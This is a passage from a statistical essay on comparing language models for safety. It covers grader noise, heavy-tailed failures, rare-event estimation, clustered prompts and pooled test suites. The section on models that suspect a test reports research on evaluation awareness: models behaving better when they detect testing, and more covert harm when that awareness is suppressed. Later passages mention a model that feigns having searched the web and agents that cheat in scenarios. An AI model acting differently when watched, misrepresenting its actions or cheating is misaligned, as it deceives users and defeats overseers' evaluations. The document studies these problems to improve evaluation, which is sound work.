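If a judge's grades contain random errors that average zero and have the same spread for every answer, those errors make the MVR more favorable to the better model.

The errors leave the difference in averages, *D*, unchanged. If we take the closest pairing of the two models' true scores and add the same error to both scores in each pair, the distances within the pairs stay the same, and each model's scores have the distribution that the noisy judge would give them. The noisy distributions are therefore no further apart than the true ones, and they may be closer, which would lower *W*. If *W* falls while *D* stays the same and favors New, the MVR falls.

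Independent errors move the paired violation ratio the other way, toward 0.5, because they make scores on the same prompt differ more, which raises *P*. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed, that grades can go slightly below 0 or above 1, and that New has zeros only on prompts where Old scored 0.7.

| Standard deviation of the judge's errors | MVR, New over Old | Paired violation ratio, New over Old |
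|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.32 |

With grading noise that has a standard deviation of only 0.1, New almost dominates Old at a tolerance of 0.05 when it shouldn't. More prompts won't correct this, because they only make the estimate of 0.046 more precise and bring the bootstrap's upper bound closer to it. Grading every answer several times does help. Averaging four independent grades cuts the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, although it doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time.

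All of this assumes the judge is equally noisy for both models. If its grades for New were more erratic than its grades for Old, the extra spread could create a violation where there was none.

Testing too few prompts usually has the opposite effect on the estimated MVR. Sampling doesn't bias the difference in averages, but random differences between two samples tend to increase the distance between them, which moves the estimate toward 0.5. As an extreme case, suppose an evaluator gives Original and Update one randomly chosen prompt each. Update gets the lower score in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, so the estimated MVR averages 0.375, although the true value is 0. New and Old are an exception, because small samples often miss New's zeros.

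Using few prompts and a noisy judge therefore causes two errors that partly cancel out. Adding prompts removes only the error that counts against the winner, which leaves the judge's error in the winner's favor.

### Models that suspect a test

Even perfectly measured scores describe only how a model behaves in a test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, warns that models can detect evaluations and behave differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

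The two models in a comparison can also differ in how much they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior, which suggests that awareness makes models look safer.

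A difference in suspicion alone can produce strict dominance. Suppose two models both score 0.9 when they suspect a test and 0.7 when they don't. If the newer one suspects a test on 43% of prompts and the older one on 36%, the newer one has exact first-order dominance, with an MVR of 0. In ordinary use, where neither suspects a test, both would score 0.7 on every prompt.

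## Rare and severe failures

A test can mislead even when a model behaves exactly as it would in ordinary use, because the sample may contain none of the model's worst answers. With 100 prompts, 37% of samples contain none of New's worst answers, and the bootstrap's upper bound is then 0. Enough extra prompts would solve this, but they may not help when there is no limit to how bad a failure can be, as with money lost or personal records exposed. A single answer can then outweigh thousands of others, and the sampling theory behind the MVR may no longer hold.

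### What a clean sample supports

Let *q* be the share of prompts on which New scores 0, with 0.9 on the rest. If *q* is below 0.5, New's CDF is *q* above Old's up to a score of 0.7 and 0.5 − *q* below it from there to 0.9. The violating area is therefore 0.7*q*, the compensating area is 0.2 × (0.5 − *q*), and

MVR(*q*) = 0.7*q* / (0.1 + 0.5*q*).

For small *q*, this is about 7*q*.

The chance that *n* random prompts contain no failures is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A sample with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, any *q* for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves values up to about 3/*n*. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, *q* could still be about 0.003. The MVR could therefore be as high as about 0.021, even though the bootstrap would give 0.

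| Prompts with no failures | Upper limit on *q* | Upper limit on MVR | Permitted factor between slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.021 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.0021 | about 480 |
| 100,000 | 0.000030 | 0.00021 | about 4,800 |

A tolerance of 0.0014, which covered every policyholder in the insurance study, would require about 15,000 clean prompts. An evaluator who thinks one catastrophic answer outweighs 5,000 small improvements needs a tolerance of 0.0007, which would require about 30,000 clean prompts.

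These limits assume that Old never fails. That is cautious, because a clean sample can't rule out rare failures by Old either, and if both models failed equally often, their failures would cancel out. The limits also assume that an unseen failure scores 0, the lowest score on the scale. If failures could score −10, the limit on the MVR from 1,000 clean prompts would rise to 0.24. If they could score −100, it would rise to 0.75, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that Old has the higher average. If the scale had no lowest score, clean prompts couldn't limit the MVR, however many there were.

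### When the averages stop settling down

Baíllo and colleagues give the conditions that scores without a limit have to meet:

- **For the first-order MVR to exist**, it is enough that both models have finite average scores. Otherwise the area between the two CDFs can be infinite.
- **For the estimate's error to approach a normal distribution**, the scores need slightly more than a finite variance. The exact condition is that ∫ √P(|*X*| > *x*) d*x*, taken from zero upward, is finite for each model's score *X*. (The two CDFs also mustn't coincide over a range of scores.)
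- **For the second-order ratio**, the same kind of result needs slightly more than a finite fourth moment, which is the average of the scores' fourth powers. The integral is now ∫ *x* √P(|*X*| > *x*) d*x*.

Scores from 0 to 1 meet all of these automatically.

Under the Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵅ, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower index *α* means a heavier tail. The three conditions hold when *α* > 1, *α* > 2 and *α* > 4, respectively.

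Suppose New still fails on 1% of prompts, but a failure can score 0 or anything lower. The shortfall of a failure below Old's 0.7 follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 0.7 and an index of 1.2. The average shortfall is 0.7 × 1.2/0.2 = 4.2, so the violating area is 0.01 × 4.2 = 0.042 and the MVR is 0.042/0.140, or 0.30. The MVR exists even though the variance of New's scores is infinite.

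With a finite variance, the error of an average shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. With an index *α* between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to *n*^(−(1 − 1/*α*)), which is *n*^(−1/6) here. Halving the error then takes 64 (2⁶) times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as much.

This happens because a few very large losses make up much of the average. The worst 1% of New's failures account for 46% of its total shortfall. A sample of 10,000 prompts with 100 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of that worst 1%. The average shortfall would then be around 2.3 instead of 4.2, giving an MVR of about 0.19. Resampling the same 100 failures can't add the missing ones. The bootstrap guarantee that Baíllo and colleagues prove doesn't cover this case, because it requires the same condition on the variance.

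### Capping the worst score

An evaluator can restore the mathematics by setting a lowest score and raising anything below it to that level. Every condition then holds, but the choice of cap changes the answer:

| Lowest score allowed | New's average shortfall when it fails | MVR, New over Old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| −10 | 2.17 | 0.18 |
| −100 | 2.90 | 0.23 |
| −1,000 | 3.38 | 0.26 |
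| No limit | 4.20 | 0.30 |

New's answers are the same in every row, but at a tolerance of 0.20 it passes with a cap at −10 and fails with a cap at −100. Capping, like relabeling New's zeros, is a decision about how much the worst cases count, even if it looks like a technical fix.

A cap is easy to defend when it matches a real limit on the harm. An AI agent that can spend at most $500 can't lose more than that, and a database with 10,000 records can't expose more than 10,000. Without such a limit, capping the harm at 10,000 records means counting a leak of ten million as no worse than a leak of 10,000. An evaluator who has to choose a cap in that case should report the MVR at several caps, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the choice.

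### Is AI harm heavy-tailed?

Much of the data on AI harm records severity as a rating instead of a loss. The MIT AI Incident Tracker data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) cover about 1,500 incidents and rate each kind of harm from 0 to 5. Such ratings put incidents in order but don't show how many times worse one was than another. Severe cases can also be too few to analyze. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated "substantial".

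*RiskNet* (2026) finds a heavy tail in news coverage of AI incidents. It grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents, and the number of reports per incident roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.53. If that exponent describes the density, as is usual, the Pareto index is 1.53, which means the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. However, news coverage measures attention rather than severity, and a harmless but funny mistake can be widely reported.

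*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on models' answers. It compared 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions, using language models to grade the severity of each error from 0 to 4. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models. This is weak evidence against heavy tails because, as Wang points out, a scale that stops at 4 can't show a true heavy tail.

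Wang also borrowed a measure, *b*, from the study of earthquakes. For each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe falls by a factor of 10ᵇ. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of questions, but *b* was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. Each extra point therefore made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. These values of *b* are rough, since the ranking of models changed a lot when Wang merged neighboring severity levels.

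The ratings' implications for harm depend on how much more harm each additional point represents. If each point meant ten times as much harm and the scale had no maximum, harm would follow a Pareto distribution with index *b*. DeepSeek's average harm would then be infinite, because its index is below 1, while Ministral's would be finite. If each point meant only twice as much harm, the indices would be 2.2 and 3.7, and both models would have a finite variance. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether the tail of harm breaks the MVR.

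Wang's data also suggest that minor failures are a poor basis for estimating severe ones. For 17 of the 21 models, extrapolating from errors on easy questions predicted too few severe errors on hard questions.

### Forecasting from near misses

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before seeing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that a prompt which nearly always gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. That chance is a continuous measure of how close the prompt came to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

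1. Estimate the probability *p* of the harmful behavior for each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

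The method extends a line from near misses, so it can't work if New's answers to its other prompts show no sign of trouble. It also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may not hold when attackers adapt to the model.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast did much worse when they used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In their analysis, this happens when the tail is heavier than the straight line allows, as with a Pareto tail, or when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably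 contain no such prompt, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred.

No forecaster can learn about a kind of prompt it never sees if the common prompts carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to have predictable tails. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk. The result is promising, but developers would have to change the model before evaluating it.

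### Making rare failures easier to sample

Other methods change how evaluators sample, most simply by asking the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, with the most likely word chosen at each step. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

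*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a model's expected failures by multiplying its failure rate under repeated sampling by the expected number of requests. Models with similar benchmark scores could differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures, although the ratio varied with the definition of failure.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so *Estimating Tail Risks* also uses importance sampling. The evaluator makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, samples answers from the copy, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that the copy is 100 times as likely to produce as the original counts as a hundredth of a failure. Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times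 fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The savings don't carry over to every task. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, the method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.000037, compared with about 0.000029 for direct sampling, so the unsafe copy made the estimate noisier.

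Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model. It starts many answers at once, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by signs of how they will end. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. The best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the standard deviation was still 0.000020, larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run would give an unreliable estimate.

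Liu and colleagues' method has another advantage for safety work, where the definition of a severe failure may change after testing. When they widened the definition and reused the old samples, estimates from the two earlier methods were about 60% too low, while those from the best versions of their method were within about 2% of the correct value.

Importance sampling can also target prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variations of each of several school mathematics problems. Failures clustered on particular details. On one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which details caused failures and sampling them more often, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling would have. Two models with accuracy above 99.9% on the same problem had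 failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4. The method works well when an evaluator can list the ways a prompt can vary, which is much harder for open-ended conversations.

A developer can instead reuse real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new OpenAI models write the next reply in conversations from earlier deployments. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. Predicted rates of misbehavior were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between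 the simulation and the real product, which more conversations wouldn't fix. A simulation can also be too small to include rare failures. One with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

### Limits, tail averages, forecasts and searches

The simplest remedy is a separate limit on severe failures. The evaluator defines in advance which answers count as severe, then checks that New's rate of them is below a fixed level before looking at the MVR. Better answers elsewhere can't make up for exceeding the limit. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random prompts if none produces a severe failure, or about 47,000 if one does. The test only counts failures, so it works however heavy the tail is.

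A limit on the rate of severe failures has the weakness of counting them all the same, so exposing a thousand records is as bad as exposing a hundred million. An evaluator could add a stricter limit for the larger leak, but showing that a model meets a limit of one in a million would take about three million prompts without such a leak.

Tail averages, which are averages over a model's worst prompts, do reflect severity. The evaluator must choose the share of prompts in advance, because New's average is worse than Old's over the worst 1% but better over the worst 5%. In a sample of 100, the worst 1% is a single prompt. Tail averages also don't solve the problem of unlimited losses. With a Pareto index of 1.2, they converge as slowly as the overall average, and with an index of 1 or less they are infinite.

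Of these remedies, only forecasts from extreme-value models are meant to cover failures beyond those an evaluator can produce. A high forecast is a good reason to investigate a model, but a low one is weaker grounds for clearing it for release, because it may only mean that the test set lacked the dangerous kind of prompt.

The choice of method should depend on how serious each kind of error is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Among the other methods, one that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, while a less biased one generally did better when both errors were penalized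 about equally. For catastrophic failures, the heavier penalty on underestimates seems right.

Targeted search is the best way to learn what the failures look like, and with importance weights it can also show how common they are. If it put New's failure rate at 0.02%, the evaluator could enter *q* = 0.0002 in the formula and get an MVR of 0.0014 without running tens of thousands of random prompts. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous, for instance when an agent has access to real systems. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't lower the limit of 3/*n* from random sampling.

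## Correlated prompts and pooled test suites

The 3/*n* limit, ASO and the basic bootstrap all assume that the *n* prompts are independent draws. Test suites often break this assumption. Evaluators may sample several answers to one prompt, write dozens of prompts from one template, or ask several questions about one passage of text. Each of these groups is a cluster, and if New fails once in a cluster, it is more likely to fail there again.

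For 1,000 clean prompts, the upper limit on New's MVR over Old was about 0.021. But if the prompts come from 50 templates, and New fails on either all or none of the prompts from each template, the suite amounts to only 50 trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 0.06, and the MVR as high as 0.32.

### The design effect

Let each cluster contain *m* scores, and let *ρ* be the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. Clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by

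1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. The formula comes from counting pairs. The average of *n* independent scores, each with variance *σ*², has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Clustering adds a covariance of *ρσ*² for every score and each of its *m* − 1 partners, or *n*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² in total. Dividing by *n*² gives an extra variance of (*m* − 1)*ρσ*²/*n*.

The effective sample size is the number of scores divided by the design effect. Suppose a model writes ten completions for each of 20,000 prompts, and the correlation within a prompt is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 200,000 scores are equivalent to about 36,000 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 2.3 times the usual estimate, which assumes independence. One completion per prompt would give 20,000 independent scores, so the other nine add the equivalent of only about 16,000. With more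 completions per prompt, the effective sample size would approach 40,000 but never exceed it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. The method estimates the extra variance directly from the data. For every pair of scores in a cluster, it multiplies their differences from the overall average, then adds up the products. It therefore allows clusters of different sizes and doesn't require a separate estimate of *ρ*.

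Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns of the table follow from the design effect if we assume all clusters in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied correlation | Effective sample size |
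|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but is worth almost three times as many independent ones.

The design effect is a formula for averages, whereas the bound on the MVR depends on whether the scores that cause the violation are clustered. Suppose a suite has 100 templates with 100 prompts each, and Old scores 0.7 on half of the prompts from every template. If New's 100 zeros are scattered at random, the bootstrap's upper bound on the MVR is about 0.077. If all 100 zeros come from one template, resampling whole templates gives an upper bound of 0.18, the same as with 100 independent prompts. At a tolerance of 0.10, New passes in the first case and fails in the second, although its score distribution is the same in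 both.

### Clusters depend on the claim

The cheating rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* come from 25 scenarios. To claim that one agent cheats less than another in those scenarios, an evaluator only needs enough runs of each agent, and can treat separate runs of a scenario as independent. If the claim is about ordinary tasks in general, the 25 scenarios are a sample from everything an agent might be asked to do.

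Running the same scenarios more times can't make up for having too few scenarios. If two runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size with 25 scenarios could never exceed 25/0.2 = 125. For an agent that cheated in 5% of runs, the margin of error on that rate would then be almost 4 percentage points, so small gaps between agents on such a tracker are weak evidence of how the agents compare elsewhere.

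A model's scores also depend on which checkpoint, or version saved during training, is tested. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much benchmark scores vary between checkpoints. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on a science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints. A checkpoint's good or bad luck affects all its scores, so resampling prompts can't measure this variation. The variation matters when claiming that New's training method is better than Old's, but not when deciding whether to release New, which is one particular checkpoint.

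### When both models answer the same prompts

Giving both models the same prompts usually has the opposite effect. If they find the same prompts hard, an unusually hard sample lowers both averages, and much of the bad luck cancels out in the difference. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. In Miller's example, two models have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller prints 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12.)

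Pairing can matter even more for dominance. Suppose a newer model scores exactly 0.05 higher than an older one on each of 100 prompts, and the older model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.95. If an evaluator resamples each model's scores separately, the older model has the higher mean in about one resample in ten, so the upper bound on the MVR is above 0.5. Resampling prompts and keeping both models' scores for each one puts the newer model ahead in every resample, so the upper bound is 0.

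For New over Old, pairing changes the standard error of the MVR by only about 1%, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from New's zeros.

When a suite has both clusters and pairs, the two effects compete. Suppose each model gives *m* answers per prompt, and let *r* be the correlation between the two models' long-run averages on the same prompt. Compared with treating every score as independent, the variance of the difference in averages changes by a factor of

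1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* − *mρr*,

if both models have the same variance and the same *ρ*. With ten answers per prompt and *ρ* = 0.5, this factor is 5.5 when *r* is 0, 3 when *r* is 0.5, and 1 when *r* is 0.9. Ignoring both clusters and pairs therefore gives the right answer only if the models agree very closely on which prompts are hard.

### The error bars in the toxicity comparison

The scores in the toxicity comparison by Nitsure and colleagues are clustered, with ten completions per prompt, and paired, because the models answer the same prompts. The paper's algorithm takes one flat list of scores for each model and resamples single scores from each list separately, so it does not keep scores from the same prompt together, either within a model or across the two models.

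The paper gives a variance formula for two models tested on the same data, but its proof that the bootstrap works assumes independent samples. The algorithm also divides the bootstrap's standard deviation by the square root of the sample size, although that standard deviation already reflects the sample size. With 200,000 scores, this would make the margin of error about 450 times too small. The extra division may be only a misprint, and the experiments may have used a correct version.

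Readers therefore can't tell how certain the order of two neighboring models is. The ranking as a whole is less doubtful, because even if all ten completions to a prompt always got the same score, about 20,000 independent prompts would remain, enough to separate models that aren't nearly equal.

### Resampling whole clusters

A bootstrap can handle clusters and pairs at the same time:

1. Group the scores by the largest unit they share. If several answers belong to each prompt and several prompts to each template, the template is the cluster.
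2. Draw as many clusters as the suite contains, at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. For every cluster drawn, keep all of both models' scores. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
4. Calculate the MVR, repeat, and find the upper bound as in the basic bootstrap.

A dominance test should use the score of each answer rather than an average for each prompt. Averaging would turn nine good answers and one terrible one into a single mediocre score, and the failure would disappear from the distribution. Miller recommends averaging by prompt for comparing average scores, where it loses nothing.

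Existing tools cover part of this procedure. A post on Indeed's engineering blog, *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), recommends a bootstrap for suites with several outputs per input. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free software library that resamples whole clusters. It compares average scores, so an evaluator would have to add the MVR.

Baíllo and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the bootstrap on matched pairs requires a maximal correlation below one. The maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by applying one function to the first model's scores and another to the second's. Two models behind the same input filter could violate this condition. If the filter blocks the same 5% of prompts for both, and only blocked prompts score 0, then each model scores 0 on exactly the same prompts, and the maximal correlation is one. The bootstrap may still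 work there, since the shared zeros cancel out in every resample, but the guarantee no longer applies.

This condition applies to pairs independent of each other, so it doesn't cover clusters of pairs. *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples* (2025) sketches an extension to clusters for household surveys, where each cluster contains several pairs of observations. Matched pairs are the special case of one pair per cluster.

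The number of clusters limits what any of these methods can do. With 25 clusters, a failure that occurs in only one is missing from 36% of resamples.

### Pooling several suites

Developers usually test a model on several suites and often pool the results. If model A almost dominates model B in every suite, using the same tolerance and score scale throughout, A also almost dominates B in the pooled scores, whatever weights the suites get.

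The proof uses the theorem that links almost dominance to a group of evaluators. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of suite *i*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let *u* be the utility function of any evaluator in the group for that tolerance. Because A almost dominates B in each suite,

E*ᵢ*[*u*(A)] ≥ E*ᵢ*[*u*(B)] for every suite *i*,

where E*ᵢ* is the expected value within suite *i*. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives

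Σ *wᵢ* E*ᵢ*[*u*(A)] ≥ Σ *wᵢ* E*ᵢ*[*u*(B)].

The two sides are the evaluator's expected utilities for the pooled scores of A and B. Since every evaluator in the group gets at least as much expected utility from A, the converse half of the theorem implies that A almost dominates B in the pool.

Passing in every suite covers more evaluators than the pooled result, which covers only those who treat a given score the same way everywhere. An evaluator may think that a 0 for dangerous advice is far worse than a 0 for a bad summary, and so use a different utility function in each suite. If the model passes in every suite, the inequalities still add up for that evaluator, as long as each function belongs to the group.

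When test suites are pooled, each suite has to have the same weight for both models. Suppose A scores 0.9 on a suite of easy prompts and 0.5 on a suite of hard ones, while B scores 0.85 and 0.45. If 80% of A's results but only 20% of B's come from the hard suite, A's pooled average is 0.58 and B's is 0.77, although A scores higher on both suites.

### A pool can hide a failed suite

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the 10,000 prompts for New and Old come from two suites, one of 9,800 requests for summaries and one of 200 requests for dangerous information.

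| Suite | New | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.9 on all 9,800 | 0.7 on 5,000 and 0.9 on 4,800 |
| Dangerous requests | 0 on 100 and 0.9 on 100 | 0.9 on all 200 |

Pooling these suites gives the same score distributions as before, so New has an MVR of 0.067 and passes at a tolerance of 0.10. But on dangerous requests New fails half the time and Old strictly dominates it, so New's MVR over Old in that suite is 1, the worst possible value.

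The pooled result depends on the suite's weight, which is 2% here only because the suite contains 2% of the prompts.

| Weight of dangerous requests | MVR, New over Old |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.067 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

New passes the test at a tolerance of 0.10 only if dangerous requests get at most about 3% of the weight, and it loses its lead in average score when they get about 18%. A developer who pools these suites should report both break-even weights, so that a reader who would give dangerous requests a tenth of the weight can see that New fails the test at that weight.

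### When pooling reverses a ranking

The theorem doesn't hold for the squared violation ratio. In this example, each suite has ten prompts.

| Suite | Model A | Model B | Squared ratio, A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 nine times, 1 once | 0.5 ten times | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.6 once, 0.7 four times, 0.8 three times, 0.9 twice | 0.6 twice, 0.7 three times, 0.8 three times, 0.9 twice | 0 |
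| Both | | | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A wins each suite separately but loses when they are pooled. A wins the first suite because of a single gain of 0.5, which has a large effect when squared. In the pool, scores from the second suite fill the range between 0.5 and 1, so that gain becomes several gaps of 0.1, whose squares are much smaller.

Something similar may have happened in the toxicity comparison by Nitsure and colleagues. When the classifier read the prompt along with the completion, Falcon 40B ranked last on both the toxic and the harmless prompts, but second on the two sets combined. Llama 2 70B ranked first on the toxic prompts and last on the combined set. Ranking by average score on a fixed scale couldn't produce Falcon's result, because a model with the lowest average on both sets also has the lowest average on any mixture of them.

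The squared ratio could explain this, as could the conversion of scores to percentiles, which depends on the answers in the pool and so changes the scale from one ranking to the next. The published table could also contain an error. Whatever the cause, the combined ranking is a poor guide to which model to use, particularly because it gives toxic prompts half of the weight and few products receive such a high proportion of them.

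### Who chooses the weights

Pooling all scores without explicit weights makes each suite count in proportion to its number of prompts, which may reflect how easy the prompts were to write. Weighting every suite equally isn't neutral either, because a developer can give one ability more influence by splitting its suite in two or adding a similar one.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect using developers' reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Listing some benchmarks several times moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weighting, and by 0.63 under their own method. That method compares the benchmarks' written descriptions and gives each benchmark less weight the more similar ones there are, so exact copies together get roughly the weight of one benchmark.

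Giving similar suites less weight guards against padding but doesn't show which abilities deserve weight. A suite on weapons isn't less important because three others resemble it, and similar suites may still supply independent evidence. The reweighting also barely changed how well the ranking predicted results on benchmarks that Lin and Lin had held out.

A pool can also combine tests that measure different things. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, compared how models ranked on an existing average of nine safety tests with how they ranked on newly generated harmful requests. The correlation was −0.016, or essentially no agreement. Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other two measured harmful language in their output. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. This shows that averaging in the other two tests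 can hide how well models refuse. It doesn't show that those two tests are worthless, since the new requests also tested refusal.

Heineman and colleagues found that removing noisy subtasks made pooled scores more reliable, even when fewer than half of the questions remained, but their aim was to predict the performance of large models from small ones. In a safety evaluation, a suite may be noisy because it contains a few rare, severe failures, so dropping it could discard the results an evaluator most needs.

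The weights for a claim about everyday performance should match the mix of requests the model will receive. For a claim about safety, the people who would bear the harm should have a say in the weights, and the developer shouldn't set them alone or after seeing the scores. Requiring New to pass in every suite avoids the need to choose weights, because the ranking then holds for all of them.

### Testing many suites and models

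Whether an evaluator needs to correct for running several tests depends on the claim. Claiming that New almost dominates Old in every suite requires no correction, because New has to pass every test at the 5% level. If New truly falls short in even one suite, the chance of a false claim is at most about 5%. However, this requirement makes real dominance easy to miss. If the tests on ten independent suites each have an 80% chance of detecting it, all ten will detect it only about 11% of the time.

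A developer who tests 20 suites and announces the ones where New passes does need a correction. If New's true MVR were exactly at the tolerance in all 20, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false pass. Three corrections are common:

- **Bonferroni** divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests uses 0.25%.
- **Holm** applies that strict level only to the strongest result. It divides by 19 for the next strongest, then by 18, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences.
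- **Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, instead of the chance of making any.

Holm is the better choice when one false claim could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where the evaluator will recheck every apparent pass.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which require 132 tests if each pair is tested in both directions. The algorithm from Nitsure and colleagues divides the significance level by the square of the number of models, so for twelve models 5% becomes about 0.035%. A percentile bootstrap then needs far more than the usual 2,000 resamples, because on average fewer than one of those would lie beyond the required percentile.

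Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models, using their published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, and all three were 1.3 percentage points or less.

Chandrahas couldn't pair the answers because only overall accuracies were public, but argues that pairing could only reduce the number of inconclusive gaps. That holds if the questions are independent, but if they are clustered, the true errors are larger and more than three gaps could be inconclusive.
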